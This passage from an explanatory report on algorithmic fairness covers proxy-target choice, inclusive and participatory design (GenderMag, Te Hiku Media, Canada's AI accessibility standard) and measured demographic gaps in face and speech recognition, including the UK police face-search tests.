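5. It trains a small model on each possible target and compares whom the models select.

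Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same with a product already in use. The test may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method based on how readily a model learns each possible outcome for each group. Its developers tried it on the health-care problem with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and report that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table above.

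Testing a proxy is much harder when nobody has a better measure to compare it with. A hospital can check costs against blood tests, but a police force that uses arrests as a proxy for crime has no record of the crimes it missed.

Adding information about each person can also make a biased proxy worse. The distance to the nearest clinic may improve a prediction of medical costs, because people who live far away use less care. But including it would lower the scores of ill people who can't get there. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health-care programmes to examine how the choice of inputs affects who gets help. A team should check that it is predicting the right thing before it adds every available field to improve accuracy.

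A different approach is to work out what causes a problem before looking for data about it. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that everyone involved with a product has a theory of the problem and that nobody's theory is complete. Usually the product's managers and engineers decide what to measure based on their own theories. Martin and colleagues want them to develop a shared theory with the people affected. They recommend system dynamics, a way of drawing and analysing causes that includes delays and feedback loops.

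Suppose a court wants fewer defendants to miss their hearings. It has records of past absences, so a data-first team would probably predict who will be absent, and judges might then detain those people. Defendants might explain that they miss hearings because they can't get time off work or have no transport. They might add that a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, which makes it harder to pay for transport to the next hearing. A diagram of these causes would show that detention could make the problem worse. It would also show what relevant information the court's records lack, such as bus routes and working hours. The court might find that it needs text-message reminders and bus tickets instead of a model.

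Early-stage guides are meant to make teams ask such questions routinely. Wang and colleagues provide 27 questions for developers to answer before they deploy a predictive system. Black and colleagues propose "pipeline cards" to help developers consider fairness at every stage of a project. The Situate AI Guidebook contains questions for public agency staff and community advocates to discuss before the agency decides whether to go ahead with a proposed system.

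Some evidence suggests that developers need the help. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, all of whom had studied machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm. The students then spent half an hour in groups analysing a real use. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one. A model trained on past transplants can only predict who would receive one. Half an hour in a classroom isn't much like a real project, but Black and colleagues have seen practitioners struggle in similar ways.

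### Deciding not to build

A guide is of little use if teams using it always decide to continue. Hanna Wallach's advice that a team should sometimes not build a product is easy to accept in general but hard to follow once a company has spent money on it. CarCorp stopped only because its models were inaccurate. If they had been right 80% of the time near the 500 line, the company would probably have gone ahead, and the effect on people below that line would have been just as much of a problem.

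Governments sometimes stop for other reasons. Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families to investigate for child abuse, but only after the state had built it and critics had published evidence of racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania.

It would probably help if teams put their decision in writing before modelling starts, including the goal, the alternatives they considered and the findings that would make them stop. For the health-care product, one such finding might have been that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The team would then have had a reason to test for this, and anyone who ignored the result would have had to explain why. A written record wouldn't stop a company determined to continue, but it would make the goal harder to change without anyone noticing.

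### Why starting with the goal isn't enough

If questions drift towards the data, making teams settle the question first may not be enough to prevent it. CRISP-DM, the most widely used guide to data-mining projects, has recommended this order since 2000. Its first step is "business understanding", in which a team learns what the organisation wants and then turns this into a data-mining problem. CarCorp's team also began with a business goal and discussed at length what it meant.

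Part of the problem, according to Passi and Barocas, is that CRISP-DM offers little guidance on how to turn a goal into something a model can predict. It also encourages teams to move back and forth between steps, which is sensible because a team often has to try its data before it knows what the data can support. But this means the question can change at any point, often because someone is trying to solve a technical problem. Barocas and colleagues add that teams make many of these choices quickly, before they know whether a project will succeed, and rarely reconsider them later.

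Someone who blames the data could reasonably cite CarCorp, because the team started with a better question and gave it up only because dealers hadn't shared their decisions. The health-care product is a stronger example of a bad question, since its maker could greatly reduce the bias with data it already had. A company in CarCorp's position would have to spend money on new data before returning to the better question.

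Holding the team to its original question might not have helped borrowers either, since the matching plan could have reproduced dealers' prejudices. A more useful rule might be to review the goal every time the target changes. CarCorp's staff would then have had to ask what would happen to people below the cutoff before adopting the 500 rule.

Even so, they might have asked only what it would mean for sales. "Business understanding" in CRISP-DM means understanding what the organisation wants, and CarCorp's customers were the dealers. Its staff could have returned to the original goal after every change without finding out what borrowers wanted, unless borrowers had helped choose the question.

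## The view that affected people are left out of design

Managers and data scientists decided what CarCorp would predict without involving the people who wanted car loans. Some designers and researchers think this kind of exclusion is the underlying cause of the harm, because the same few people choose the question, the data and the method. If nobody on a team has been refused a loan, the team may not know what a refused borrower would want to find out, so it won't think to collect that information.

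This view combines two claims. The first is that affected people know things the team doesn't, so a product will be better if they help design it. The second is that people have a right to a say in systems that affect them, whether or not the product improves. Measuring results can test the first claim but can't settle the second, although research can show whether people really had a say.

### Disability as a mismatch

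Inclusive design means designing with and for people whom existing products exclude. One influential version comes from the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, which Jutta Treviranus founded and directs. This version treats disability as a mismatch between a person and a product or place. Someone in a wheelchair can cross a street with kerb ramps but not one without them, so the kerb is part of the disability.

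Microsoft's *Inclusive 101*, a guide that thanks Treviranus, connects this idea to a change at the World Health Organization. In 1980 the organisation defined disability as a person's inability to do something in the normal way. It now describes disability as an interaction between a person's body and the society they live in. For a designer, this means that exclusion is a fault in the product, which a team can fix, although better design can't remove pain or exhaustion.

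The centre describes inclusive design in three dimensions, one of which is recognising that each person is unique. In the centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One*, Treviranus notes that a building's door has to suit everyone, whereas a website can offer each visitor a different door. Treviranus therefore recommends "one-size-fits-one" designs that adjust to each person. These should be part of the ordinary product, because a separate version for disabled people costs more and soon stops working with other software. People should also control the adjustments themselves, rather than have the software decide what they need.

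The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *What is inclusive design?* recommends that teams include people who can't use the current design and let them guide the work. These people should help plan the process instead of joining one that others have planned. The design tools have to be accessible too, or disabled people can't do the designing. At each round, the team asks who is still missing.

The remaining dimension is to consider effects beyond the product. A solution for some people can create barriers for others, and a design for people with unusual needs can help many more. Treviranus lists email and voice recognition among the technologies that began as such designs.

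Treviranus says the framework has no testable criteria or ordered checklist because people and situations vary too much. This makes the framework adaptable, but it also means that a company can easily claim to practise inclusive design and that the claim is hard to disprove.

### People far from the average

Treviranus has a more specific criticism of machine learning. In 2015, Treviranus tested several models that guided automated vehicles through intersections, using the example of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards. According to *We Count*, every model directed the vehicle to drive on, which would have hit her. The developers said the models needed training on more examples of wheelchair users. When Treviranus retested the models after this training, they made the same decision with greater confidence.

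A simple formula shows how this can happen. If something has occurred in k out of n cases, a common estimate of the chance that it will occur next time is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Suppose a model is trained on data from 8 wheelchair users, all moving forwards, and estimates a 90% chance that the next one will move forwards. With data from 998 wheelchair users, all moving forwards, the estimate rises to 99.9%. The extra data improve the prediction for most wheelchair users but make it worse for Treviranus's friend. Including people like her in proportion to their numbers hardly helps. If one of the 998 had moved backwards, the estimate would still be 99.8%.

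Treviranus concludes that fair representation in the data won't protect people who are far from the average. Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes a similar 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that AI may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the training data include them. Disabled people also differ greatly from each other, so a separate average for them can hide failures just as an overall average can. The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends reporting results separately for disabled people, but doesn't consider this enough. It also advises against relying on AI for people or situations unlike those in the training data.

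The wheelchair test is a good illustration but weak evidence about cars. DREDF, a US disability rights organisation, describes such evidence as anecdotal. Models from 2015 were also far less capable than current ones. A model that tracked the direction of the wheels, or that slowed down whenever its predictions were uncertain, might have avoided the friend even if its training data had included no one like her.

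Treviranus also overstates the general argument in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, writing that statistical findings are accurate for the average person and wrong for people at the edges. Someone can be unusual in one respect and ordinary in another, and the problem arises when the way they are unusual affects the prediction. For example, a person who pushes a wheelchair backwards may have a typical credit history, and a lender's model may predict their repayments well.

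Treviranus has tried a technical remedy, the "lawnmower of justice", which reduces the number of very similar examples in the middle of the data so that those at the edges have more influence on the model. This resembles the reweighting that Hashimoto and colleagues used. Treviranus reports that systems of this kind cope better with change and unexpected events, but gives no measurements. Treviranus does not reject AI as such, and in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* calls it life-changing when it turns images, speech or sound into a form that a disabled person can use.

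### Canada's standard

According to OCAD University, Treviranus also chaired the committee that wrote a Canadian standard on AI and disability, which the government released on 3 December 2025. The standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), uses "statistical discrimination" to mean the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and treats this harm as separate from biased data. Economists usually use the same term to mean judging individuals by the average of their group.

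The standard requires an organisation to check, before each use of a dataset, that the data, the method and the task suit each other, and to involve relevant disabled people in the check. This requirement is directly relevant to data-first and method-first development. The standard gives the example of face images from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them without disabilities, photographed in controlled conditions. An airline could use these data for a tool that helps flight attendants check passports, provided that a person can identify passengers just as quickly, but a building owner shouldn't use them for a door that opens only when it recognises a face.

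The standard also requires organisations to

- announce publicly that they intend to use an AI system, and notify national disability organisations;
- pay disabled people or their organisations to test a system's accessibility before they introduce it;
- report its performance separately for disabled people;
- obtain disabled people's informed consent to AI-assisted decisions, and offer an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a person with relevant expertise;
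- keep a public register of harms, barriers and contested decisions;
- stop using a system that no longer meets the criteria for accessibility or fairness, until they have fixed it.

An alternative has to be as quick, cheap and convenient as the AI system, because someone who can refuse an automated decision only by waiting three months has little choice. But even a good alternative can reduce privacy. Treviranus notes that people who ask for special treatment often have to disclose personal information, such as a disability, to get it. A human decision may also be unfair, as the New York police stops showed, which is presumably why the standard calls for expertise.

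Disabled people would have considerable influence under these rules. Organisations must include them in governance and work with national disability organisations to set the limits of acceptable risk. However, the organisation still decides whether to buy or build the system, and the standard gives disabled people no veto. The standard is also voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. The standard is therefore more useful at present as a detailed proposal than as evidence of what organisations do.

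### Microsoft's design process

Microsoft's inclusive design methods are probably the most widely used. Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft's new Inclusive Design Toolkit is designed for the brain* reports that people have downloaded the 2015 toolkit more than 2 million times and that about 80,000 Microsoft employees have had training in it. The toolkit's three principles are to recognise exclusion, learn from diversity, and "solve for one, extend to many".

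Microsoft's *Inclusive activity cards* turn these into exercises for five phases of a project:

1. To get oriented, team members discuss general questions, such as what they would trust a computer to do and what they would trust only a person to do.
2. To frame the problem, they interview someone with a permanent disability about what that person likes to do and where difficulties arise. They then look for people with similar temporary or situational limits. A device for someone with one arm might also suit someone with an injured wrist or a parent holding a baby.
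3. To generate ideas, they list the mismatches they found, turn each into a question about how to improve the product, and choose three to work on. They also ask whether the technology they have in mind is the simplest or most appropriate one.
4. They build cheap prototypes, for example from paper or clay, and watch people use them.
5. To improve the design, they check it against different places, social settings and times of day, and revise it.

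The phase 3 question about technology could stop a method-first team from using a model where a simple form would do. But by then the team already has a favourite idea and may find reasons to keep it.

Microsoft's main argument for the approach is that it helps more people than a team might expect. About 26,000 people a year in the United States lose all or part of an arm, but more than 20 million have a similar limitation if temporary and situational limitations are included. The larger figure may persuade a company to pay for the work, but it can also shift attention away from the people the work began with. They make up about 0.13% of the 20 million, so they would hardly affect an average satisfaction score. A parent holding a baby can put the baby down if the device is awkward to use, but someone with one arm has no comparable option.

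The process also leaves the important choices to the company. In phase 3, team members pick the three problems that interest them most, so they may drop the one that matters most to the person they interviewed. Microsoft warns teams against relying only on blindfolds and earplugs to understand disability. It has also published prompts for asking a language model whom a product might exclude, which it describes as a starting point to check with disabled people. A team short of time might still use the simulation or the prompts without consulting disabled people.

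### Walking through a product as someone else

GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is a more precise method that a team can use without recruiting anyone. It is based on five ways people differ when solving problems with technology: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motivation, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by following a process or by experimenting. Women and men differ statistically on these, although people of any gender can have any combination.

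The method represents these differences through three invented users. "Abi" avoids risk, has lower confidence than other users, wants to finish a task, gathers a lot of information and learns by following a process. "Tim" is at the other end of each scale, and "Pat" has a mixture. The team works as follows:

1. It chooses one of these users and gives them a suitable age, job and background, without changing the five problem-solving traits.
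2. It picks a task and breaks it into smaller goals and actions.
3. For each goal, it asks whether the user would think of it.
4. For each action, it asks whether the user would take it and, afterwards, whether they would know that they had done the right thing.
5. It answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" and explains why. An answer of "no" or "maybe" points to a possible fault.

A fault that would affect people with a certain trait more than others is an inclusivity bug. The idea is that a product that works for both Abi and Tim should also work for everyone in between.

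Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, studied three teams that used the method on their own AI products. One team was explaining how an AI player chose its moves in a board game. Another had a tool that warned grape growers about frost damage, already in use across a US state. The third was designing a tool to tell growers when to irrigate. All three chose Abi. They found 83 instances of six types of bug in the information that their AI products showed to users:

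| What the user might be unable to tell | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI's output means | 27 | 14 |
| Why the information is worth looking at | 19 | 10 |
| What to do next | 12 | 8 |
| How the AI's inputs relate to its output | 9 | 7 |
| The details needed to use the information | 9 | 4 |
| What has changed in the output | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 83 | 47 |

For example, the irrigation tool marked one plot of vines as "OK". The team thought Abi would want to check such a brief answer, and might spend time studying sensor graphs instead of moving on to another plot that needed water. Elsewhere, the team made the tool's graphs easier to act on, for instance by adding a tap symbol to show when to irrigate.

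The 83 faults are developers' predictions rather than observed failures. Anderson and colleagues sorted the teams' "no" and "maybe" answers into types. Two researchers independently classified 20% of the data with 84% agreement, and one of them classified the rest. One or two researchers also took part in the sessions where the teams looked for faults, so teams working without researchers might find fewer. But the teams never repeated the exercise as Tim, and doing so might have revealed more.

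The original method overlooked users who disbelieve the AI, which is an important gap for AI products. In the first five sessions, no team considered that Abi might be such a user. After one team pointed this out, the researchers asked two of the teams to consider each action twice, once for a user who believed the AI and once for a user who doubted it. The frost team then realised that the tool offered no next step to a grower who doubted a warning. One member said the tool assumed that the user believed it.

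Only the game team tested its fixes on outside people. In a laboratory experiment, 69 people with no formal training in AI used either the original version or the corrected one. Those with the corrected version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, and the measure of gender equity in their understanding improved by 45%. They were not significantly better at predicting the AI's next move. The study reports no test of the two farming tools' fixes with growers. It therefore provides reasonable evidence that GenderMag can improve one product's explanations, but no evidence that it reduced growers' grape losses.

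An invented user such as Abi also can't replace a real one when the team may be working on the wrong problem, because the team chooses the task before the walkthrough starts and Abi can't object to it. Anderson and colleagues mention that some farmers can't afford equipment to protect crops from frost. A real farmer in that position might tell the team that a clearer warning is useless without cheaper protection.

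### From consultation to control

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a US policy analyst, described public participation as a ladder. At the bottom, officials manipulate people or try to change their attitudes. In the middle, officials inform and consult people but still make the decisions. At the top, people share power with officials or control a programme themselves.

The same range exists in product design. The company behind the voice assistant that cuts off people who stammer could ask some of them how long the assistant should wait, then decide for itself. It could employ them to design and test a better version. It could agree not to release the product until an organisation of people who stammer approves it. Or that organisation could own the recordings, decide what to build and hire the engineers. All four arrangements count as participation, but only the last two let people who stammer stop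 the product.

Who takes part also matters. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish several meanings of a diverse group. It might contain equal numbers from each background, match the population, or give extra places to historically excluded people. The choice makes a large difference for a small minority. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a panel of 20 that matches the population will usually include none of its members. A company could therefore truthfully call its panel representative without hearing from the people its product serves worst.

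The design justice movement argues for the upper end of Arnstein's ladder. Sasha Costanza-Chock's book *Design Justice* (2020) begins with airport body scanners. A security officer presses a button for male or female, and the software compares the passenger's body with its norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and non-binary, expects the software to flag something whichever button the officer presses, which leads to a search. Collecting scans of more trans people might reduce the alarms, but it wouldn't give trans travellers a say in whether airports should scan bodies this way.

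Costanza-Chock wants affected communities to lead design, with professional designers in a supporting role, and asks who receives the credit, money and control. Microsoft's process can produce a useful product without changing who receives them. Design justice also encourages designers to look at what already works in a community before they propose something new, which is the opposite of method-first development.

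It is difficult to decide who speaks for a community. Its leaders may overlook their own minorities, and its members may disagree. Some trans travellers might want more accurate scanners soon, while others want airports to get rid of them. Giving the community control doesn't remove the disagreement, but it lets the people who have to live with the result settle it.

### Māori speech recognition

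Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is a leading example of community control. It had decades of recordings of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, including elders who had grown up with it. Transcribing them by hand would have taken a very long time, so it decided to build speech recognition. It started from this need and chose both the method and the data to meet it.

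Karen Hao described the project in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Te Hiku explained its purpose to Māori communities and ran a competition in which people read phrases aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded around 300 hours of speech with matching text. Te Hiku used the recordings to train a model that reached about 86% accuracy.

Te Hiku kept control of the recordings instead of publishing them openly. Its licence draws on kaitiakitanga, a Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner, and allows only uses that benefit Māori. It has turned down companies that wanted the data. Its leaders connect this policy to the time when New Zealand schools punished children for speaking Māori. They don't want companies from elsewhere to sell the language back to Māori people.

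The case shows that a community organisation can build a working product from a fairly small dataset, and that people may contribute willingly when they trust whoever is asking. This may be hard to repeat, because Te Hiku already had an audience, an archive, technical staff and a goal that many Māori people shared. Te Hiku also controls only its own data. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 general-purpose speech model, on web recordings that included te reo Māori, and Te Hiku's staff objected. Their objection is mainly about who has the right to decide, which a defender of general-purpose models would not settle by replying that Whisper is free and may help Māori speakers.

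### Token, unpaid or too late

Some of the sharpest criticism of participation comes from people who support its aims. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look fair. They note that machine learning already depends on a great deal of unacknowledged participation. For example, people label images when they solve online puzzles to prove that they are human, and they receive no pay or influence. Short consultations can also be exploitative if a team takes what it needs and leaves.

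*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation that improves a model's performance from participation that lets people explore what they want. One of its cases is the struggle over Māori data. The paper also warns that participation can't replace democratic government, since a company chooses whom to invite and can end the arrangement.

Consulting affected people late makes these problems worse. Suppose a company has spent $2 million on a face-recognition door before it invites disabled people to test it. The testers can probably get the camera lowered, but they are unlikely to persuade the company to install a card reader instead, even if that would have cost much less at the start.

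Supporters of participation reply that these criticisms are arguments for doing it properly. The Canadian standard is meant to address several of them by requiring payment, involvement from the earliest stage, and public notice. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise participation as work and to share their failures so that others can learn. These remedies address pay and timing more easily than power, because a company can pay people well, involve them early, and still ignore them.

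Companies object that participation takes time and that volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer. They also may not want to give others a veto over products for which they are legally responsible. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that a diverse group may be slower to agree, partly because its members question each other's assumptions. They think this questioning can make decisions more reliable, even when a company wants to move faster. They also object to valuing diversity only for its effect on performance, because this makes excluded people justify their presence when no one else has to.

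### How much power participants have

Research suggests that participants seldom have much control in practice. Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consulted people on limited matters and rarely let them decide what to build or whether to build it.

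Kallina, Bohné and Singh reached a similar conclusion about companies in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). They compared 56 guidance documents with 130 survey responses and 10 interviews from practitioners. The guidance recommended involving people to prevent harm and share power. In practice, companies mainly involved people to please customers and comply with rules. This would tend to leave out people like CarCorp's borrowers, who were affected by the product but weren't its customers.

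Involving people in a public project doesn't guarantee them power over it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, opposed a welfare model but could only advise the city.

These studies describe how organisations arrange participation. Counting how often participants changed a project's goal or stopped it would measure their influence more directly, but such counts seem to be rare. They would also be ambiguous. If participants never stop a project, they may have no power, or the teams may be proposing only things that people want. To tell which, researchers would have to record what happened after participants objected.

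### Testing whether participation helps

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that researchers should say exactly how diversity is supposed to improve a group's work before testing whether it does. The same applies to the participation of affected people. They might supply facts that the team lacks, in which case a few good interviews could be enough. Their presence might make team members question their own assumptions, in which case affected people would need to attend meetings. Or the benefit might come from their power to refuse, in which case even excellent interviews would achieve little.

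An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give many teams the same broad goal and budget, then randomly assign them to work alone, use a method such as GenderMag, consult affected people, or share the final decision with them. Budgets would need to be equal because extra time and money might improve any team's product. The researchers would then test the products on affected people who had not taken part in the design. They would also have to count abandoned projects, because error rates can only be measured for products that were built.

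Testing whether participation by affected people helps teams notice serious problems would be expensive. Suppose 40% of teams working alone notice a serious problem and participation raises that to 60%. Researchers would need about 95 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The GenderMag field study had three teams in total.

An easier approach is to ask teams to write down their plan before they involve anyone, then compare it with what they do afterwards. Another is to test the result of a participatory project against existing practice. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with a US charity that distributes donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped to build a model of how they would share out the food, and the models voted on where each donation should go. The researchers found that this made both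 the process and the distribution of food fairer. This is encouraging, but a comparison with an algorithm designed by experts alone would show more clearly how much the participants contributed.

If a company built a model of te reo Māori without asking anyone, Te Hiku would object that the decision belonged to Māori people, even if the model were just as accurate. The objection would therefore stand even if a large experiment found no improvement from involving affected people.

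## Do more data and larger models close the gaps?

Unlike Te Hiku's objection to Whisper, many complaints about machine-learning products concern accuracy, so more data and larger models might resolve them. Products that process faces, speech and text are good places to check, because researchers measured gaps in them years ago and have done so again since.

The gap between two groups' error rates can shrink in absolute terms while growing in relative terms. Suppose a product fails for 10% of the majority and 20% of a minority, and a new version fails for 1% and 3%. The difference has fallen from 10 percentage points to 2, but the minority's error rate has gone from twice the majority's to three times. Someone deciding whether to rely on the product will mostly care about the 3%. The ratio matters more to anyone asking who bears the remaining errors, such as a court looking at wrongful arrests.

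### Guessing gender from a face

Software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman performs a different task from software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. People often quote results on guessing gender as if they applied to matching faces.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately software classifies gender from photographs of faces. In two collections that researchers used to test face software, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a better balance of gender and skin type. They ran these photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese supplier Face++. No product had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women ranged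 from 20.8% to 34.7%.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for women:

| Company | Darker skin, 2017 | Lighter skin, 2017 | Ratio, 2017 | Darker skin, 2018 | Lighter skin, 2018 | Ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.7% | 12 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
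| Face++ | 34.5% | 6.0% | 5.8 | 4.1% | 1.0% | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 7.1% | 4.9 | 17.0% | 2.4% | 7.2 |
| Amazon | – | – | – | 31.4% | 7.1% | 4.4 |
| Kairos | – | – | – | 22.5% | 6.4% | 3.5 |

All three named companies greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. At IBM, the ratio of these errors to errors on lighter-skinned women still rose, because the latter fell proportionally more. The re-test used the same photographs, so the improvement on other faces may have been smaller.

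Amazon and Kairos had access to much the same advances in the field as the named companies, but in 2018 they still did about as badly on darker-skinned women as those companies had a year earlier. This suggests that the gap closed where a company worked on it, perhaps because of the bad publicity, and that the field's general advances weren't enough to close it. Microsoft said it had both collected more varied training photographs and improved its model, so its results can't separate the effect of data from that of method.

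### Matching one face with another

Face-matching software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. A missed match is usually a nuisance in one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, but a false match in a police search of many photographs can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

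In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. East Asian and African faces tended to produce more false matches than Eastern European faces. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which is good evidence that training data matter. A few very accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches, according to a passage reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

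NIST still tracks these differences in *FRTE Demographics*, which it last updated in March 2025. It sets a separate threshold for each algorithm to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then reports the best and worst rates among 50 groups defined by age, sex and region of birth. NIST lists having too few examples of a group in the training data as one possible cause of extra false matches. Missed matches depend more on photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Fixing the training data could therefore still leave a gap caused by how the photos are taken.

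Searching a large database magnifies small differences between groups in the rate of false matches. Suppose the chance that a stranger's photograph falsely matches is one in 10 million for one group and one in a million for another. Both risks are negligible when comparing against a single photograph, but they rise to about 1% and 9.5% against 100,000 photographs of people from the same group. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so developers have to test searches directly.

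Overall accuracy has continued to improve. In a set of slides, Grother, who leads the NIST tests, charts one developer's missed matches from 2017 to 2026 and describes "broad durable gains". Grother also identifies the risk that organisations keep using old algorithms.

### The UK police search

British police provide an example of that risk. They use software from Cognitec to compare pictures from CCTV, phones and doorbells with about 19 million custody photographs, and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The version in use dates from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec has updated the software several times since.

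The UK's measurement institute tested that version for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it didn't, so any match was false. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

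| Threshold | True matches found, everyone | False matches, Black volunteers | False matches, white volunteers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | – |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 | – |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 | about 140 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 | 4.4 |

As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the false match rates for Black and white volunteers grows sevenfold in percentage points, while the ratio between them drops from about 140 to 4.4. A supplier who wanted to look fair could quote the ratio at 0.70, even though more than half the searches for Black volunteers gave a false match at that threshold. The ratio of 140 is unreliable because the margin of error on the rate for white volunteers is as large as the rate itself, but chance can't explain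 the difference between the groups.

An average for Black volunteers also hides a large difference between women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of different Black women, possibly because its developers trained it on photographs of too few Black women. A shortage of their photographs in the database can't explain the difference, because the database was balanced.

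The 0.90 threshold that removes false matches creates a different gap. At that setting, the software missed 13.1% of Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 8.7% of white and 2.1% of Asian volunteers. A missed match in a criminal investigation does little harm to the person in the picture, but at an automated border gate it would delay them. A setting that suits one use may therefore be unfair in another.

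Who the police search for also affects who is wrongly identified as a candidate. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black people would be the subject of about 10% of searches but make up 25% of the wrong top candidates. Most candidates come from the same group as the person in the picture, so if police searched for more Black suspects, more innocent Black people would appear in the results, even if the algorithm worked equally well for every group.

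The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software found every true match and made no false ones on the same photographs, for any group, across a wide range of thresholds. At a looser threshold, where 2.0% of all searches gave a false match, the rates were 2.4% for Black volunteers and 1.5% for white ones. The ratio between the two groups' rates was far larger for the old software at a similar overall rate, so a better threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement. The newer algorithm has reduced both the errors and the inequality between groups.

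Some of the old pattern returns when the new software runs at a very strict threshold. At the setting where it missed 5% of people overall, it missed 7.5% of Black volunteers and 4.8% of white volunteers. The ratio of about 1.6 is close to the old software's 1.5 at its strictest setting.

The algorithm could still make errors in use despite its perfect score on this test. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many from CCTV. If the searches were independent, zero false matches in 3,914 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. The police database is over 100 times as large as the test database, so if every added photograph raised the chance of a false match equally, 0.08% would become about 8%. The new algorithm probably does much better than that, since even its highest-scoring wrong match was well below a sensible threshold, but only a test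 on the full database with real police images could establish this.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 after learning of the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later, after forces complained. The Home Office wouldn't disclose the current threshold, but it says the software finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

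Officers have to check every result, and the police had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators didn't know they needed further evidence before acting. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) also reports that some users had uploaded blurred pictures. American cases are a reason not to rely on human checks alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests by March 2026. One of the people arrested was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video of the crime wasn't pregnant.

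### Recognising speech

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

(words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than 20% of the clips from Black speakers had at least half their words wrong, compared with less than 2% of those from white speakers. A transcript that bad is close to useless, so the gap in average error rates understates the gap in how often the systems failed completely.

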